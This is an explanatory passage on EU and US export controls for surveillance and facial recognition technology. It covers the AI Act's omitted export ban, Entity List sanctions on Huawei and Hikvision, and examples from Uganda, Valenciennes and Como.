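The EU controls exports of surveillance systems mainly through its dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The current version has applied since September 2021. Companies need a licence to export anything on the regulation's list, which includes some equipment for intercepting phone and internet traffic but not ordinary facial recognition.

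Article 5 extends the regulation to unlisted surveillance tools. If a Swedish company wanted to sell crowd-scanning software to a foreign police force, it would need a licence once its government warned it that the buyer might use the software for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company itself learned that the buyer intended such use, it would have to tell the authorities, who would decide whether to require a licence. But the article covers only tools specially designed for covert surveillance, and software connected to visible street cameras may not qualify. Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, some facial recognition software could qualify, depending on its design.

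In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the AI Act's bans to European companies selling banned systems abroad. Negotiators left this out of the final law, so European companies can still sell foreign police the live biometric scanning systems that the Act restricts at home. Supporters of an export ban see this as a double standard. Opponents can answer that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers instead. That is often true, but the same argument applies to almost any export control that other countries do not share.

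The United States regulates trade in surveillance systems partly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence. The Commerce Department added Huawei in May 2019. In October it added Hikvision, Megvii and several other companies for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China's Xinjiang region. The list makes it harder for these companies to get American parts but does not forbid them to sell cameras to countries such as Uganda. In July 2024 the department also proposed requiring licences for exports of facial recognition designed for mass surveillance, but it had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office.

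There is little evidence that these controls have stopped sales to third countries. Hikvision's revenue outside China rose from about 14 billion yuan in 2018 to about 24 billion in 2023, though it might have grown faster without the listing. Huawei's camera poles were still going up in Kampala three months after its own listing.

The clearest effect of trade restrictions on an existing surveillance contract was on camera repairs in Uganda. In a May 2026 letter, President Museveni wrote that the government hired a Ugandan firm, Dealan Associates, to maintain the cameras after the US and EU sanctioned Huawei in 2019. He accused officials of withholding the firm's payment to demand kickbacks, according to Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal*. His account may simplify the reasons for the change, since the EU did not sanction Huawei that year and the American listing did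 not bar the company from servicing its own equipment.

Voluntary bans by American companies do not fully explain China's tilt towards exporting to weak democracies and autocracies either. Three of the 23 American companies in the trade study had limited such sales: IBM by type of government, Microsoft to police departments and Google to all governments. China's tilt was smaller but still present in deals made before the first of these bans, in 2018.

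The buyer's own law has had a clearer effect. Valenciennes could not use the facial recognition in its free cameras because French law did not generally allow it, and Huawei later withdrew from the city. Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy* reports that Huawei demonstrated its products in Como in September 2018, and that the city then held a tender in which the only bidder won and installed Huawei's technology. In 2020 Italy's privacy regulator ruled that the city had no legal basis for using its facial recognition.
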